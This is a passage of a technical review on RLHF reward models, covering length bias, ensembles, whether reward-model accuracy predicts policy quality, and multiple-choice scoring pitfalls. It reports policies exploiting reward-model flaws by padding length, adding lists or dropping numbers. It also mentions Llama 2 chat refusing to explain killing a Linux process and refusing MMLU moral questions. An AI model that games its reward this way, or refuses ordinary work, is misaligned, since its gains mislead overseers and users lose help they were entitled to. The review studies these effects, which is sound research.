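### How much of the reward is length?

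Length is the best-studied feature that reward models overrate. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three datasets: WebGPT (questions with human preference labels), Stack (technical questions with labels based on upvotes) and RLCD (conversations with machine-made labels). To measure how much of the reward gain didn't come from longer answers, they sorted answers into 20-token length bands and compared rewards before and after PPO within each band. They then repeated the training with a reward based only on how close an answer came to a target length. They used language models as simulated annotators to compare the results with the supervised model's answers.

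| Dataset | Average tokens before and after PPO | Reward gain not due to length | Win rate, learned reward | Win rate, length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2.0% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 53.4% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27.2% | 63% | 64% |

The WebGPT figure is uncertain because PPO lengthened the answers so much that few length bands contained answers from both models. With a stronger KL penalty, the share was still small, at 15.1%. Stack's share may be higher partly because its answers were already close to a length limit before PPO.

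Policies trained to maximize a simple length-based reward matched the win rates of policies trained with a reward model learned from thousands of preferences, so win rates of this size are not evidence that a reward model has taught the policy anything about content. The simulated annotators' bias toward length doesn't fully account for the match. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers from the supervised model averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of the time, while answers from the policy trained on length alone averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discouraged padding and repetition, so the policy had to write more descriptive answers to reach the target length. When they removed the penalty, the win rate fell to 53%.

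They also tried penalising length, leaving long answers out of the updates and strengthening the KL penalty. These measures often shortened answers considerably, but answers were still longer than before PPO, and in several settings the reward did not rise. The authors trace the problem mainly to the reward models, whose scores on WebGPT had a correlation of 0.72 with answer length.

### Two published runs

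DeepSeek reported a clear case in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper on its reasoning model. The company trained a reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 answer pairs labelled by another of its models, DeepSeek-V3, and chose the pairs so that preferred and rejected answers had similar lengths overall. Even so, when the company trained a policy against this reward model, the reward rose while performance on Codeforces, a set of competitive programming problems, fell.

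The paper attributes the drop to biases or inaccuracies in the reward model. Its evidence is a single pair of curves, and because the reward model scored general helpfulness, the curves don't show whether everyday answers got worse too. In response, the team used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of reinforcement learning. For mathematics, code and logic, DeepSeek used rule-based checks throughout, because it had found that policies exploit learned reward models in long runs.

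Amazon researchers followed a similar principle with a 106-billion-parameter model. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes eight stages of post-training, with RLHF last because its reward is the easiest to exploit. The researchers scored answers with an open reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B. When an over-long answer had a positive score, they subtracted a penalty that grew linearly with the answer's length.

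Every five steps, the team also used the same Skywork reward model to score the policy's answers to prompts from Arena-Hard v2, a public test of open-ended questions. Only the prompts were external in this check, which the paper calls an external diagnostic. The scores could therefore show whether gains were confined to the training prompts, but not whether the policy was exploiting the reward model's errors.

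Stronger evidence came from separate tests of the iteration 29 checkpoint, which the team released. With Claude Sonnet 4 as judge, its Arena-Hard win rate rose from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. The benchmarks tracked during the run, which covered mathematics and instruction following, moved by at most 1.3 points. This was one run, so it can't show how much the length penalty or the early stop contributed.

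Earlier attempts had worse results. Training on the unfiltered version of the same prompt set noticeably reduced coding and instruction-following ability. With prompts from another dataset, HelpSteer3, reward rose slowly, which on its own would have favoured continuing the run, but scientific reasoning and instruction following declined. Chang and colleagues concluded that the reward model could not reliably score responses to those more complex prompts.

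### Combining several reward models

If reward models make different mistakes, an answer that one of them overrates should get lower scores from the others. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, using a design much like Gao and colleagues'. In some runs, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among people. They trained five reward models that differed only in their random seeds and combined the scores by taking the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

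Suppose four of the five models score an answer 0.5 and the fifth scores it 3.0. Its mean score is 1.0, which is higher than that of an answer all five score 0.8. Taking the minimum score, or subtracting half the variance (1.0) from the mean, gives the first answer 0.5 and the second 0.8, so either rule ranks the second answer higher.

In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers, the two cautious rules prevented any decline in gold reward, but the plain mean did not prevent it when the labels were noisy. With PPO, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization on their own and prevented it when combined with a small KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2 to prevent overoptimization, which noticeably lowered the final gold reward.

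Eisenstein and colleagues got less encouraging results with human preference data. Ensembles of reward models built on different pretrained models did best, winning 90% of comparisons in best-of-n summarisation, compared with 87.3% for ensembles built on the same pretrained model and 85.3% for single reward models. But all members of an ensemble shared some errors, and policies exploited them. The share of assistant answers written as lists rose to about 50%, from roughly 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for general quality, and contained far fewer numbers when it was for factual consistency.

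Averaging several reward models can't remove the errors they share. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that an ensemble of n unbiased reward models approaches the best attainable gold reward at a rate of 1/√n, but flaws common to all the models limit the gain. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give the error variance of an average of J models as σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J), where σ² is the variance of one model's errors and ρ is the average correlation between two models' errors. In their tests, four models were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. That corresponds to a ρ of about 0.56, at which even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only 1.8 independent ones.

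Afrin and Shihab also prove that disagreement within an ensemble can't expose a shared error, because the scores would look the same if the answer were that good. Detecting a shared error requires outside evidence, such as an answer key. They used five reward models to score 32 attempts by a small language model at each of 120 grade-school math problems. At least one attempt was correct on about 37% of the problems, but the attempt with the highest average score was correct on only 10%. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores reliably beat the average.

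## Does a more accurate reward model produce a better language model?

Very inaccurate reward models train worse policies, but among reasonably accurate ones, higher accuracy is a poor guide to which will train the best policy. Developers want such a guide because it is expensive to complete an RLHF run with every candidate and grade the results. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) point out in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* that a bad result would still not show whether the reward model or the policy training was at fault.

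Measuring a reward model's accuracy requires only labelled answers. Accuracy depends only on how the model ranks those answers, so it can be compared across reward models whose scores use different arbitrary scales. At first, developers mostly measured it on held-out pairs from their own preference data. *The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) put the usual maximum on such pairs at 60% to 75%. *RewardBench* (2024) then introduced the first shared test, a set of prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected answer.

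### How the benchmarks compute accuracy

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), the successor to *RewardBench*, has 1,865 prompts, each with one correct answer and three wrong ones. Most of the prompts are unpublished questions from real users. A reward model gets credit only if it scores the correct answer above all three others, so guessing scores 25%, compared with 50% when there are only two answers. A model that ranked 80% of pairs correctly would pass 0.8³, or 51%, of these tests if its mistakes were independent.

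The final score is the average over six domains. For factual questions, two language models had to agree on which answers were accurate. A program checked whether answers followed precise instructions, such as avoiding the letter u, and the researchers checked every mathematics item by hand. The Ties domain has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. On these questions, a reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the gaps among the right answers.

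The other main benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), has two parts, one labelled by human votes and the other by correctness. For the first, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, took 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. Accuracy on this part is how often the reward model agrees with the visitor, excluding ties. For the second, they sampled 32 answers to each of 2,555 questions from tests with checkable solutions, then measured how often a reward model scored a correct answer above an incorrect one by the same language model.

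The second task is hard because the two answers often look alike. The best reward model got 69% of these pairs right on average. On programming problems, two well-known reward models, Nemotron-4-340B-Reward and InternLM2-7B-Reward, did slightly worse than chance, at 49% and 44%.

### Early doubts

In 2023, Lambert and Calandra questioned whether a reward model that is more accurate on such tests would produce a better policy. They described RLHF as three loosely connected parts: training the reward model, training the policy and evaluating the result. Each part has its own objective, and developers tend to assume that improving one improves the others. Lambert and Calandra used the term "objective mismatch" for when this assumption fails. One of their examples was a Llama 2 chat model that refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, apparently because its training had rewarded caution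 about violent language. Their position paper didn't measure how common the problem was.

*The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (Yanjun Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which language models trained with moderately accurate reward models did better than those trained with the most accurate ones.

Wen and colleagues tested the relationship more systematically. They trained ten reward models from the same Llama 3 model, flipping a different share of the preference labels for each. They then used each reward model as the gold standard and the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 combinations. For each combination, they divided the gold reward a policy gained from training on the proxy by the gold reward it would have gained from training on the gold model.

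More accurate reward models generally gave better results. The rank correlation between accuracy and this ratio was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for PPO. The paper calls the relationship weak, which seems to understate these correlations, but policies trained with about equally accurate reward models still had very different results. The experiment's design probably also inflated the correlations, since the reward models shared a base model and differed mainly in the amount of label noise.

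Accuracy would be enough to judge a reward model if the model's errors were all independent, normally distributed noise, because we could then use it to work out how much of each gain in proxy reward is real. In the experiments, some proxies followed this pattern and lost almost no gold reward under heavy optimisation. Others with similar accuracy lost gold reward in the way Gao and colleagues had measured.

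How informative accuracy was also depended on which answers the test compared. For PPO, accuracy was most informative on pairs of a top-ranked and a middling answer. For best-of-n, pairs of a middling and a poor answer were more useful. Wen and colleagues suggest that PPO moves the policy further, so the reward model is ranking very good answers for more of the run.

### Testing benchmarks against trained policies

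Frick and colleagues made the best case for proxy tests by training language models with different reward models and asking people to judge the results. They had nine popular reward models each score 16 answers by Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, they used the top-scoring answer as the chosen one and a random lower-ranked answer as the rejected one. They then used DPO to train a separate copy of the Llama model on each reward model's dataset. They put the nine trained models and three baselines on Chatbot Arena for six days, where people cast 12,190 votes.

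The best of the nine policies had an Arena score of 1216 and the worst 1172, so the best would be expected to win about 56% of direct comparisons with the worst. Four of the nine scored slightly below the original Llama model's 1178, though by less than the margin of error.

Accuracy on human votes predicted these scores better than any other PPE metric, with a correlation of 0.77. The correlation rose to 0.80 when Frick and colleagues used a reward model's accuracy on its weaker categories of prompt instead of its average accuracy, perhaps because a policy can exploit any weak area. How correctly a reward model ranked 20 existing language models overall had almost no predictive value. Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the outcome.

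Nine reward models is a small sample for this comparison. A correlation of 0.77 among nine models has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 0.95, and the researchers compared dozens of combinations of metrics and prompt categories. Both the benchmark's labels and the final scores came from Chatbot Arena visitors, so accuracy on human votes had an advantage as a predictor. When the researchers adjusted the final scores for style, the human-vote metrics predicted them slightly less well, while the correctness metrics did as well as before.

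They also warn that their results may not hold for PPO. Malik and colleagues tested both best-of-n and PPO and got quite different results. In best-of-16 sampling with 113 reward models, the RewardBench 2 score correlated at 0.87 with average performance on seven tasks. They then used 17 reward models to train a version of Tülu 3 8B with PPO. Before PPO, this policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks.

| Reward models used | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 score, seven tasks | Score after PPO, nine tasks |
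|---|---|---|---|
| Nine decent models built on Tülu 3 8B | 49.8 to 68.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Three poor models built on Tülu 3 8B | 6.1 to 42.0 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Two built on Tülu 3 8B but trained on preference data with other prompts | 65.6 to 66.7 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

The poor reward models gave poor results, so the benchmark can screen them out. But among the nine decent ones, a 19-point gap on the benchmark made almost no difference after PPO, and the best policy came from a reward model that scored only 55.6. The reward model with the highest benchmark score, 72.9, barely improved the policy, although it was the best of the 17 at picking one answer from 16.

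Malik and colleagues attribute this last result to lineage. The Llama-based reward models and the Tülu policy descend from the same pretrained model but had different post-training. The gap remained when the researchers changed the KL penalty, and the same pattern appeared on other accuracy benchmarks. They advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own model instead of downloading the top scorer. This advice is compatible with Eisenstein and colleagues' finding that an evaluator should have different pretraining from the reward model used in training, because a reward model can train a policy well without being a good independent check on the result.

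### Why the spread of scores matters

One reason for the difference between best-of-n and PPO is that best-of-n uses only the order of the scores. A reward model that ranks all answers perfectly is therefore always the best choice for best-of-n. The DPO experiment by Frick and colleagues also used only the order. In PPO and similar methods, the distances between scores also affect each update.

Suppose a policy gives a good and a bad answer 50% probability each. One reward model scores them 1 and 0, and another scores them 0.51 and 0.49. Both are 100% accurate. In a simple policy-gradient update, the push toward the good answer is its probability times its advantage. This is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 with the first reward model and 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 with the second, so the policy learns 50 times more slowly with the second.

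*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines reward variance as the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to the policy's own answers to a prompt. The paper proves that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the reward variance to the power −1/3. If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, this minimum time rises tenfold. The bound applies to increases in true quality as well as in the proxy reward.

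A reward model can rank every answer correctly and still produce almost no variance, because it can give nearly the same score to all the answers that the policy is likely to produce. Razin and colleagues prove that training with such a model can be arbitrarily slow, while training with one that misranks nearly every pair can be fast if it gives one good answer a much higher score than the rest. Because the variance depends on which answers are likely, the better of two reward models can differ from policy to policy.

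The researchers tested the idea by training a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with RLOO, a method that compares each answer's reward with the average for the other answers to the same prompt. An existing reward model, ArmoRM, served as the true reward. They trained five proxy reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from an existing dataset. They made a sixth, perfectly accurate proxy by compressing the true reward's scores without changing their order. They then put all the reward models on a common scale. The table shows four of the six proxies.

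| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy trained on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Proxy trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Proxy trained on the dataset's answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfectly accurate proxy with compressed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
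| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the compressed proxy raised true quality much more slowly than training on less accurate proxies. In the first couple of epochs, the policy even improved faster with a proxy than with the true reward. After one epoch, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers. The negative correlation is partly due to the experiment's design, because one of the six proxies had both perfect accuracy and the lowest variance.

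Variance mostly affects how fast a policy learns, while accuracy affects whether it learns the right thing. In longer runs, the gains from proxies levelled off sooner and could turn into losses. In a second experiment with public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in proxy reward for every policy, but not a larger rise in true reward, because its accuracy was low. In the first experiment, an average of variance and accuracy predicted early gains best, with a correlation of 0.94, though across only six proxies.

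GRPO divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation, which would cancel a uniform compression like the one in the 0.51 and 0.49 example. Razin and colleagues still report that the practical implications of their theory also held with GRPO.

### Errors that do no harm

Accuracy also counts all mistakes equally. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss et al., 2026) shows that a reward model's errors can slow training, speed it up or make no difference, depending on the policy.

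In their main example, the best answer has a true reward of 1, a mediocre answer has 0.8 and all others have −1. Suppose the policy initially gives the best answer a probability of 1%, the mediocre one 10% and the bad ones 89% in total. The average reward is then −0.80. The push on an answer is its probability multiplied by how far its reward is above the average, which is 0.01 × 1.80 = 0.018 for the best answer and 0.10 × 1.60 = 0.16 for the mediocre one. The mediocre answer gets almost nine times as strong a push because the policy produces it ten times as often.

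As the mediocre answer becomes more common, the average reward approaches 0.8, and the best answer's advantage shrinks toward 0.2. Shang and colleagues prove that if the best answer is rare enough at the start, its probability falls until the policy gives the mediocre answer almost every time. The policy can then stay stuck for arbitrarily long, even though the reward contains no errors.

If a reward model wrongly scores the mediocre answer −1, the average reward is −0.98. The push on the best answer is then about 0.020 and the push on the mediocre one is slightly negative, so the policy moves straight toward the best answer. The low score would count as a mistake in an accuracy test, because the reward model no longer ranks the mediocre answer above the bad ones.

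The researchers saw a similar effect when they trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO to satisfy two constraints at once. When one constraint was much easier than the other, giving half credit for each could lead the policy to learn only the easy one, while rewarding only answers that satisfied both could teach it both. Partial credit worked better in some other cases.

Reward model errors usually matter little if the wrongly scored answer still scores below the policy's average, since training will make it rarer anyway. They also matter little if the policy almost never gives the answer, but only for a limited amount of training. In the three-answer example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, an overrated answer that began at 2% reached 86% in the ideal policy when the KL penalty was weak.

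Shang and colleagues derived harm-aware accuracy from this theory. It doesn't count a wrong ranking as an error if every rejected answer scores below the policy's average for that prompt. For instance, if the average is 0.5, a reward model isn't penalized for scoring the chosen answer 0.1 and the rejected one 0.3, because training would discourage both.

They compared harm-aware accuracy with ordinary accuracy on four language models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. They trained each language model three times with each of 13 reward models and scored the true gain with ArmoRM, which was not one of the 13. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain better, and the reward model that scored highest on it usually produced a larger gain than the one with the highest ordinary accuracy. But no version of accuracy reached a rank correlation of 0.4 with the gain, and some correlations were negative.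 With 13 reward models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.56 to differ significantly from zero at the 5% level.

The result was similar when Shang and colleagues used a different reward model to score the gain, or had a GPT model judge win rates. Every measure of the "true" gain was still an automatic score, so flaws in the graders could explain part of the weak correlation. The experiments also used fairly small policies.

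### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Many newer reward models are generative, meaning they write an analysis of two answers before naming the better one. Researchers can therefore check the model's stated reasons as well as its verdict. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two such models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracies differed by less than one percentage point on each of three benchmarks.

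They then used each one to train a Qwen3-8B policy with PPO under identical settings. The policy earned +1 when the reward model preferred its answer to another language model's reference answer, and −1 when it did not or when the answer was too long. Reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy's average score on tests of mathematics, science, coding, instruction following and conversation kept improving with Qwen3-14B as the reward model, but collapsed with RRM-32B. The paper plots this collapse but does not give the policy's final score.

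Lai and colleagues explain the difference by what they call spurious correctness. In their illustration, a user says that a presentation went terribly. A reward model correctly prefers the more sympathetic reply, but only because it has bullet points. A policy trained on such verdicts could learn to write bullet points instead of sympathetic replies. The spurious-correctness rate is the share of correct verdicts whose stated reasons don't match a reference explanation:

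| Benchmark | Accuracy, Qwen3-14B | Accuracy, RRM-32B | Spurious correctness, Qwen3-14B | Spurious correctness, RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| RewardBench 2, as pairs | 87.9% | 88.5% | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| PPE, human preferences | 65.2% | 65.1% | 36.9% | 62.4% |

On HelpSteer3, RRM-32B therefore gave the right verdict for a matching reason on only 30.6% of all pairs, compared with 44.5% for Qwen3-14B. Across the reward models in the study, this combined score correlated with the average performance of the trained policies at 0.92 to 0.96, depending on the benchmark. Accuracy alone correlated with it at 0.22 to 0.38.

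Comparing two reward models can't establish what caused the collapse, since they differ in much more than their stated reasons. Qwen3-14B also belongs to the same model family as the policy, which may have helped, given what Malik and colleagues found about lineage. The correlations include only a few more reward models, two of which were trained to do well on the combined score.

The measure of spurious correctness also depends heavily on one language model, Gemini 3 Pro, which wrote the reference explanations and then judged whether each reward model's reasons matched them. For two of the benchmarks, Gemini was given only the preference labels, so its explanations were guesses, and a reward model with a different but valid reason could count as spurious. Gemini's judgments agreed well with human ones on 53 examples, with an F1 score of 0.90. Those examples all came from HelpSteer3 and used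 explanations by Qwen3-14B, so the check did not cover RRM-32B or the two benchmarks with guessed reasons.

In a second, better-controlled experiment, Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B as reward models in two ways. One method rewarded correct verdicts, and the other, R-Align, rewarded them only when the reasons also matched the reference. They then used each version to train a Qwen3-8B policy, which started with an average score of 53.9.

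| Reward model | Accuracy on RewardBench 2 | Spurious correctness on RewardBench 2 | Policy's average score after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no further training | 82.7% | 24.6% | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on verdicts | 89.2% | 25.9% | 57.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, R-Align | 89.8% | 21.7% | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, no further training | 87.9% | 20.1% | 59.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained on verdicts | 88.1% | 29.0% | 59.4 |
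| Qwen3-14B, R-Align | 92.0% | 14.6% | 61.7 |

Training the smaller reward model on verdicts raised its accuracy by 6.5 points, but the resulting policy was slightly worse. The larger model fits the explanation less well, because its spurious correctness rose by almost nine points and yet its policy was slightly better. R-Align produced the best policy at both sizes, but the better reasons may not be the only cause. Its reward models were also the most accurate on this benchmark, and it gave them extra information from Gemini's explanations.

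The averages also obscure a trade-off between benchmarks. With the untrained Qwen3-14B as reward model, the policy's score on Arena-Hard rose from 26.5 to 51.0, but its score on a 2025 mathematics competition fell from 67.6 to 64.1.

*Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) later found the same side effect of training on verdicts alone. Its reward models list criteria, compare two answers on each criterion and then choose a winner. Training only on the final choice raised the accuracy of that choice on HelpSteer3 from 72.8% to 74.9%, but lowered the accuracy of the comparisons on individual criteria from 58.6% to 54.3%. When the training also rewarded those comparisons and guided the choice of criteria, the two figures rose to 76.7% and 65.8%. The reference comparisons came from human comments that a language model had put into a structured form.

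## What do multiple-choice benchmarks detect of RLHF's effect?

Benchmarks with an answer key don't use a reward model for grading. Multiple-choice tests are a common kind, and one of the best known is MMLU, which covers 57 academic and professional subjects. These tests mostly measure knowledge that a model acquired in pretraining, so RLHF tends to change their scores very little, even when it changes the model's answers a great deal. Small changes in score also need careful interpretation, because a program has to convert the model's probabilities or text into a choice before comparing it with the key.

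### Three ways to score a question

The program can compare the probabilities that the model gives to the letters A, B, C and D as its next token. It can also compare the probabilities of each option's full text, often adjusting for length because longer texts are less probable. Or it can let the model write an answer and search the text for the choice. *Look at the Text* (2024) explains that researchers relied on probabilities for models such as GPT-3 because those models followed instructions too poorly for anyone to interpret their free text. Instruction-tuned models can state an answer, but many evaluations kept using probabilities.

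The methods can give different results for the same model. One question in *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) asks several models for the average speed of a girl who runs 100 metres in 20 seconds. The options are A) 2 m/s, B) 5 m/s, C) 20 m/s and D) 25 m/s. The written answer in the table is real output from the base model Qwen2.5-7B, but the probabilities are hypothetical. The last row uses a convention from mathematics benchmarks, where the model often has to put its final answer inside a typesetting command that draws a box.

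| Scoring method | What the program finds | Choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter probabilities | A 1%, B 2%, C 4%, D 1%. The other 92% goes to words that would open a worked solution | C | Wrong |
| Probabilities of the full options | "20 m/s" is more probable than "5 m/s", perhaps because 20 appears in the question | C | Wrong |
| Written answer, any clear statement counts | "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." | B | Right |
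| Written answer, only a boxed letter counts | No box | None | Wrong |

The first method is especially risky after RLHF. Chat training encourages a model to open with a phrase such as "Sure", which leaves little probability for the answer letters. Ranking the letters by probability is then a poor way to predict the answer the model writes.

In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) measured how often the most probable answer letter differed from the written choice in six instruction-tuned models. They asked each question ten times, with the options in a different order each time. On MMLU, the two differed 51.4% of the time for Llama 2 7B Chat, whose accuracy was 34.9% by letter probabilities and 41.0% by written answers. For the 70-billion-parameter version, they differed 13.2% of the time, and the accuracies were 53.9% and 55.6%. A team that scored a model by letter probabilities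 before and after RLHF could therefore record a loss of several points that does not appear in the model's written answers.

Refusals can lower a model's score when a benchmark grades written answers. Llama 2 7B Chat refused every question in MMLU's moral scenarios section, so it scored zero there. Scoring by the probabilities the model assigns to the answer letters avoids this problem because it always yields a choice.

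Letter probabilities are also sensitive to the wording of the prompt. When Wang and colleagues gave Llama 2 70B Chat opinion questions with a dummy example that ended in "Answer: C", the most probable letter was C about 85% of the time, compared with 32% when the prompt only told the model to start with a letter. In five of the six models, written answers were more stable than letter probabilities when the options were shuffled.

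Option order can still affect written answers. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (Han, 2026) tested this on KoBBQ, a Korean test of social bias whose three options include "unknown". Han asked one model 1,402 questions that lacked the evidence for a definite answer. The model saw each question three times, with every option appearing once in each position. On 7.8% of the questions, it switched between "unknown" and a definite answer only because the options had moved.

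Most of these switches cancelled out in the average, so a single fixed order misstated the share of "unknown" answers by only 0.21 percentage points. But Han had set a pass mark of 93% in advance. Across ten orderings of the options, the same model's result ranged from 92.6% to 93.2%, and it passed under two of them.

### Scores before and after RLHF

Ouyang and colleagues reported benchmark scores for each step of training the largest InstructGPT model, which show where its losses arose:

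| Test | GPT-3 | After supervised fine-tuning | After PPO | After PPO with text prediction mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag, accuracy | 78.1% | 75.3% | 74.3% | 80.7% |
| DROP, F1 score | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |

Most of the decline in HellaSwag and DROP scores came from supervised fine-tuning, before the model had received any reward. A reader who compared only GPT-3 and the finished model would wrongly attribute the whole decline to PPO. Mixing text prediction into PPO training raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's but left the DROP score far below it.

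DROP is a reading test with short free-form answers, and its F1 score measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the reference answer. If the reference is "24" and the model writes "Denver scored 24 points overall", one word in five matches, so precision is 0.2, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.33. Some of the fall in F1 after RLHF may therefore come from longer answers rather than worse reading.

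OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared the model before and after RLHF on multiple-choice exams. The average was 73.7% before and 74.0% after, with individual exams moving in both directions. OpenAI concluded that the model's exam ability came mainly from pretraining. On TruthfulQA, however, where the wrong options include common sayings and other tempting falsehoods, the base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5, and the large improvement came after RLHF. Multiple-choice tests can evidently detect RLHF's effect when their options target something that the training changes. (OpenAI had not checked whether its RLHF data overlapped with TruthfulQA.)

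Accuracy also doesn't measure a model's confidence. A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives a probability of 80% are correct. The GPT-4 base model came close to this on a subset of MMLU, but post-training made its calibration much worse. The exam averages could not show this change, because a model gets the same credit for a correct answer at 60% confidence as at 99%.

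*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) shows that RLHF doesn't always raise calibration error. It compares the confidence that models state in words with their accuracy, before and after PPO. When Llama 3 8B reasoned step by step on the word problems of GSM8K, the average gap fell from 0.44 to 0.26, but accuracy also rose from 55% to 74%. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was its accuracy plus the gap, or about 98% before PPO and more than 99% after. Calibration error would then have fallen only because accuracy rose. For Mistral 7B answering without written reasoning, the gap grew slightly on all three question sets.

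Recent before-and-after tables also show small benchmark changes alongside large changes in other measures. Chang and colleagues found that RLHF greatly raised Rufus-Air's creative-writing win rate, but its score on IFBench, a test of instruction following, rose only from 80.0% to 80.7%. Its score on the AIME mathematics competition fell from 85.0% to 83.75% on the 2024 problems and stayed at 90.0% on the 2025 problems. Each year's AIME has 30 problems, so a drop of 1.25 points is less than half a problem.

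Their scores on GPQA, a multiple-choice science test with 198 questions, can vary without any further training. The same checkpoint scored 71.1% in one table and 73.4% in another, so a two-point change between training stages would be weak evidence that training had an effect.

Han's study measured more of what such scores leave out. It used supervised fine-tuning and DPO instead of a reward model. Han first trained Qwen3.8-27B to write short, plain Korean, using 519 rewritten answers, and then trained it with DPO to avoid stereotyped answers:

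| Measure | Base model | After style training | After safety DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on KoBBQ questions with enough evidence | 88.2% | 89.8% | 88.6% |
| "Unknown" on KoBBQ questions without enough evidence | 81.4% | 80.1% | 92.8% |
| Median length of ordinary answers, in characters | at least 1,329 | 152 | 165 |
| Ordinary answers with bullet points | 97.3% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary answers with stray non-Korean text | 9.1% | 4.9% | 20.7% |

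A standard accuracy score would cover only the first row. The second row also comes from multiple choice, but it requires questions whose right answer is "unknown". No multiple-choice score would have shown that DPO left fragments of Chinese in many ordinary answers.

Style training also cut the share of expected risk warnings that the model included in answers about investments, from 27.6% to 6.1%. When Han told both models how long their answers should be, the gap shrank to about five points or less, so shorter answers could account for most of the drop. Han could not confirm afterwards that the right checkpoint had produced each set of these answers.

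### Gains that come from the answer format

A benchmark score can also rise because training has made the answers easier for the scoring program to find. Lyu studied models trained on mathematics with verifiable rewards, but RLHF also changes how models present their answers, so it could raise scores in the same way.

Lyu saved the outputs of base models and their trained versions and scored them with several answer extractors, the programs that search the text for a choice. For Qwen2.5-7B on 500 questions from ARC-Challenge, a school science test, the apparent gain from training depended heavily on the extractor:

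| What the extractor accepts | Gain in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|
| Only a boxed answer | +30.6 |
| A boxed answer or an explicit statement in the text (Lyu's own extractor) | +9.8 |
| A boxed answer first, then letters found in the text | +1.0 |
| Only a line beginning "Answer:" | −1.8 |

The trained model put more of its answers in boxes, while the base model mostly stated them in ordinary sentences. Lyu's own extractor missed some options that the base model wrote on a separate line, so even 9.8 overstates the improvement.

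Across four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models and three multiple-choice benchmarks, the average gain was 22.5 points with extractors from public code and 4.0 points with Lyu's extractor. By this measure, 82% of the 22.5-point gain came from a change of format. The figure was 79% when the prompt asked for a boxed answer, and 77% when language models read the responses in place of Lyu's extractor.

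Lyu chose the prompts and applied some extractors to benchmarks for which their developers don't use them, so these percentages are not estimates for published results. In a 32-billion-parameter model trained with another recipe, format accounted for only about 2% of the gain. That base model already boxed almost every answer when asked. Any team that has kept its outputs can check for the problem by scoring them again with a second extractor.

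### Contamination and random rewards

Contamination, the presence of test questions in training data, can make a score reflect memorization. OpenAI found that it had accidentally included parts of BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, in GPT-4's training data, so it left that benchmark out of its results. Chang and colleagues searched the nine million examples in their supervised data for overlap with their benchmarks and removed 4,187 of them. Most of the confirmed matches with mathematics and science tests were exact or near-exact copies of AIME 2024 problems. Chang and colleagues caution that such searches can't rule out all contamination.

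Later training can make answers memorised in pretraining easier to produce, so contamination may raise a model's scores more after RLHF than before it. This is one explanation for a surprising result from 2025.

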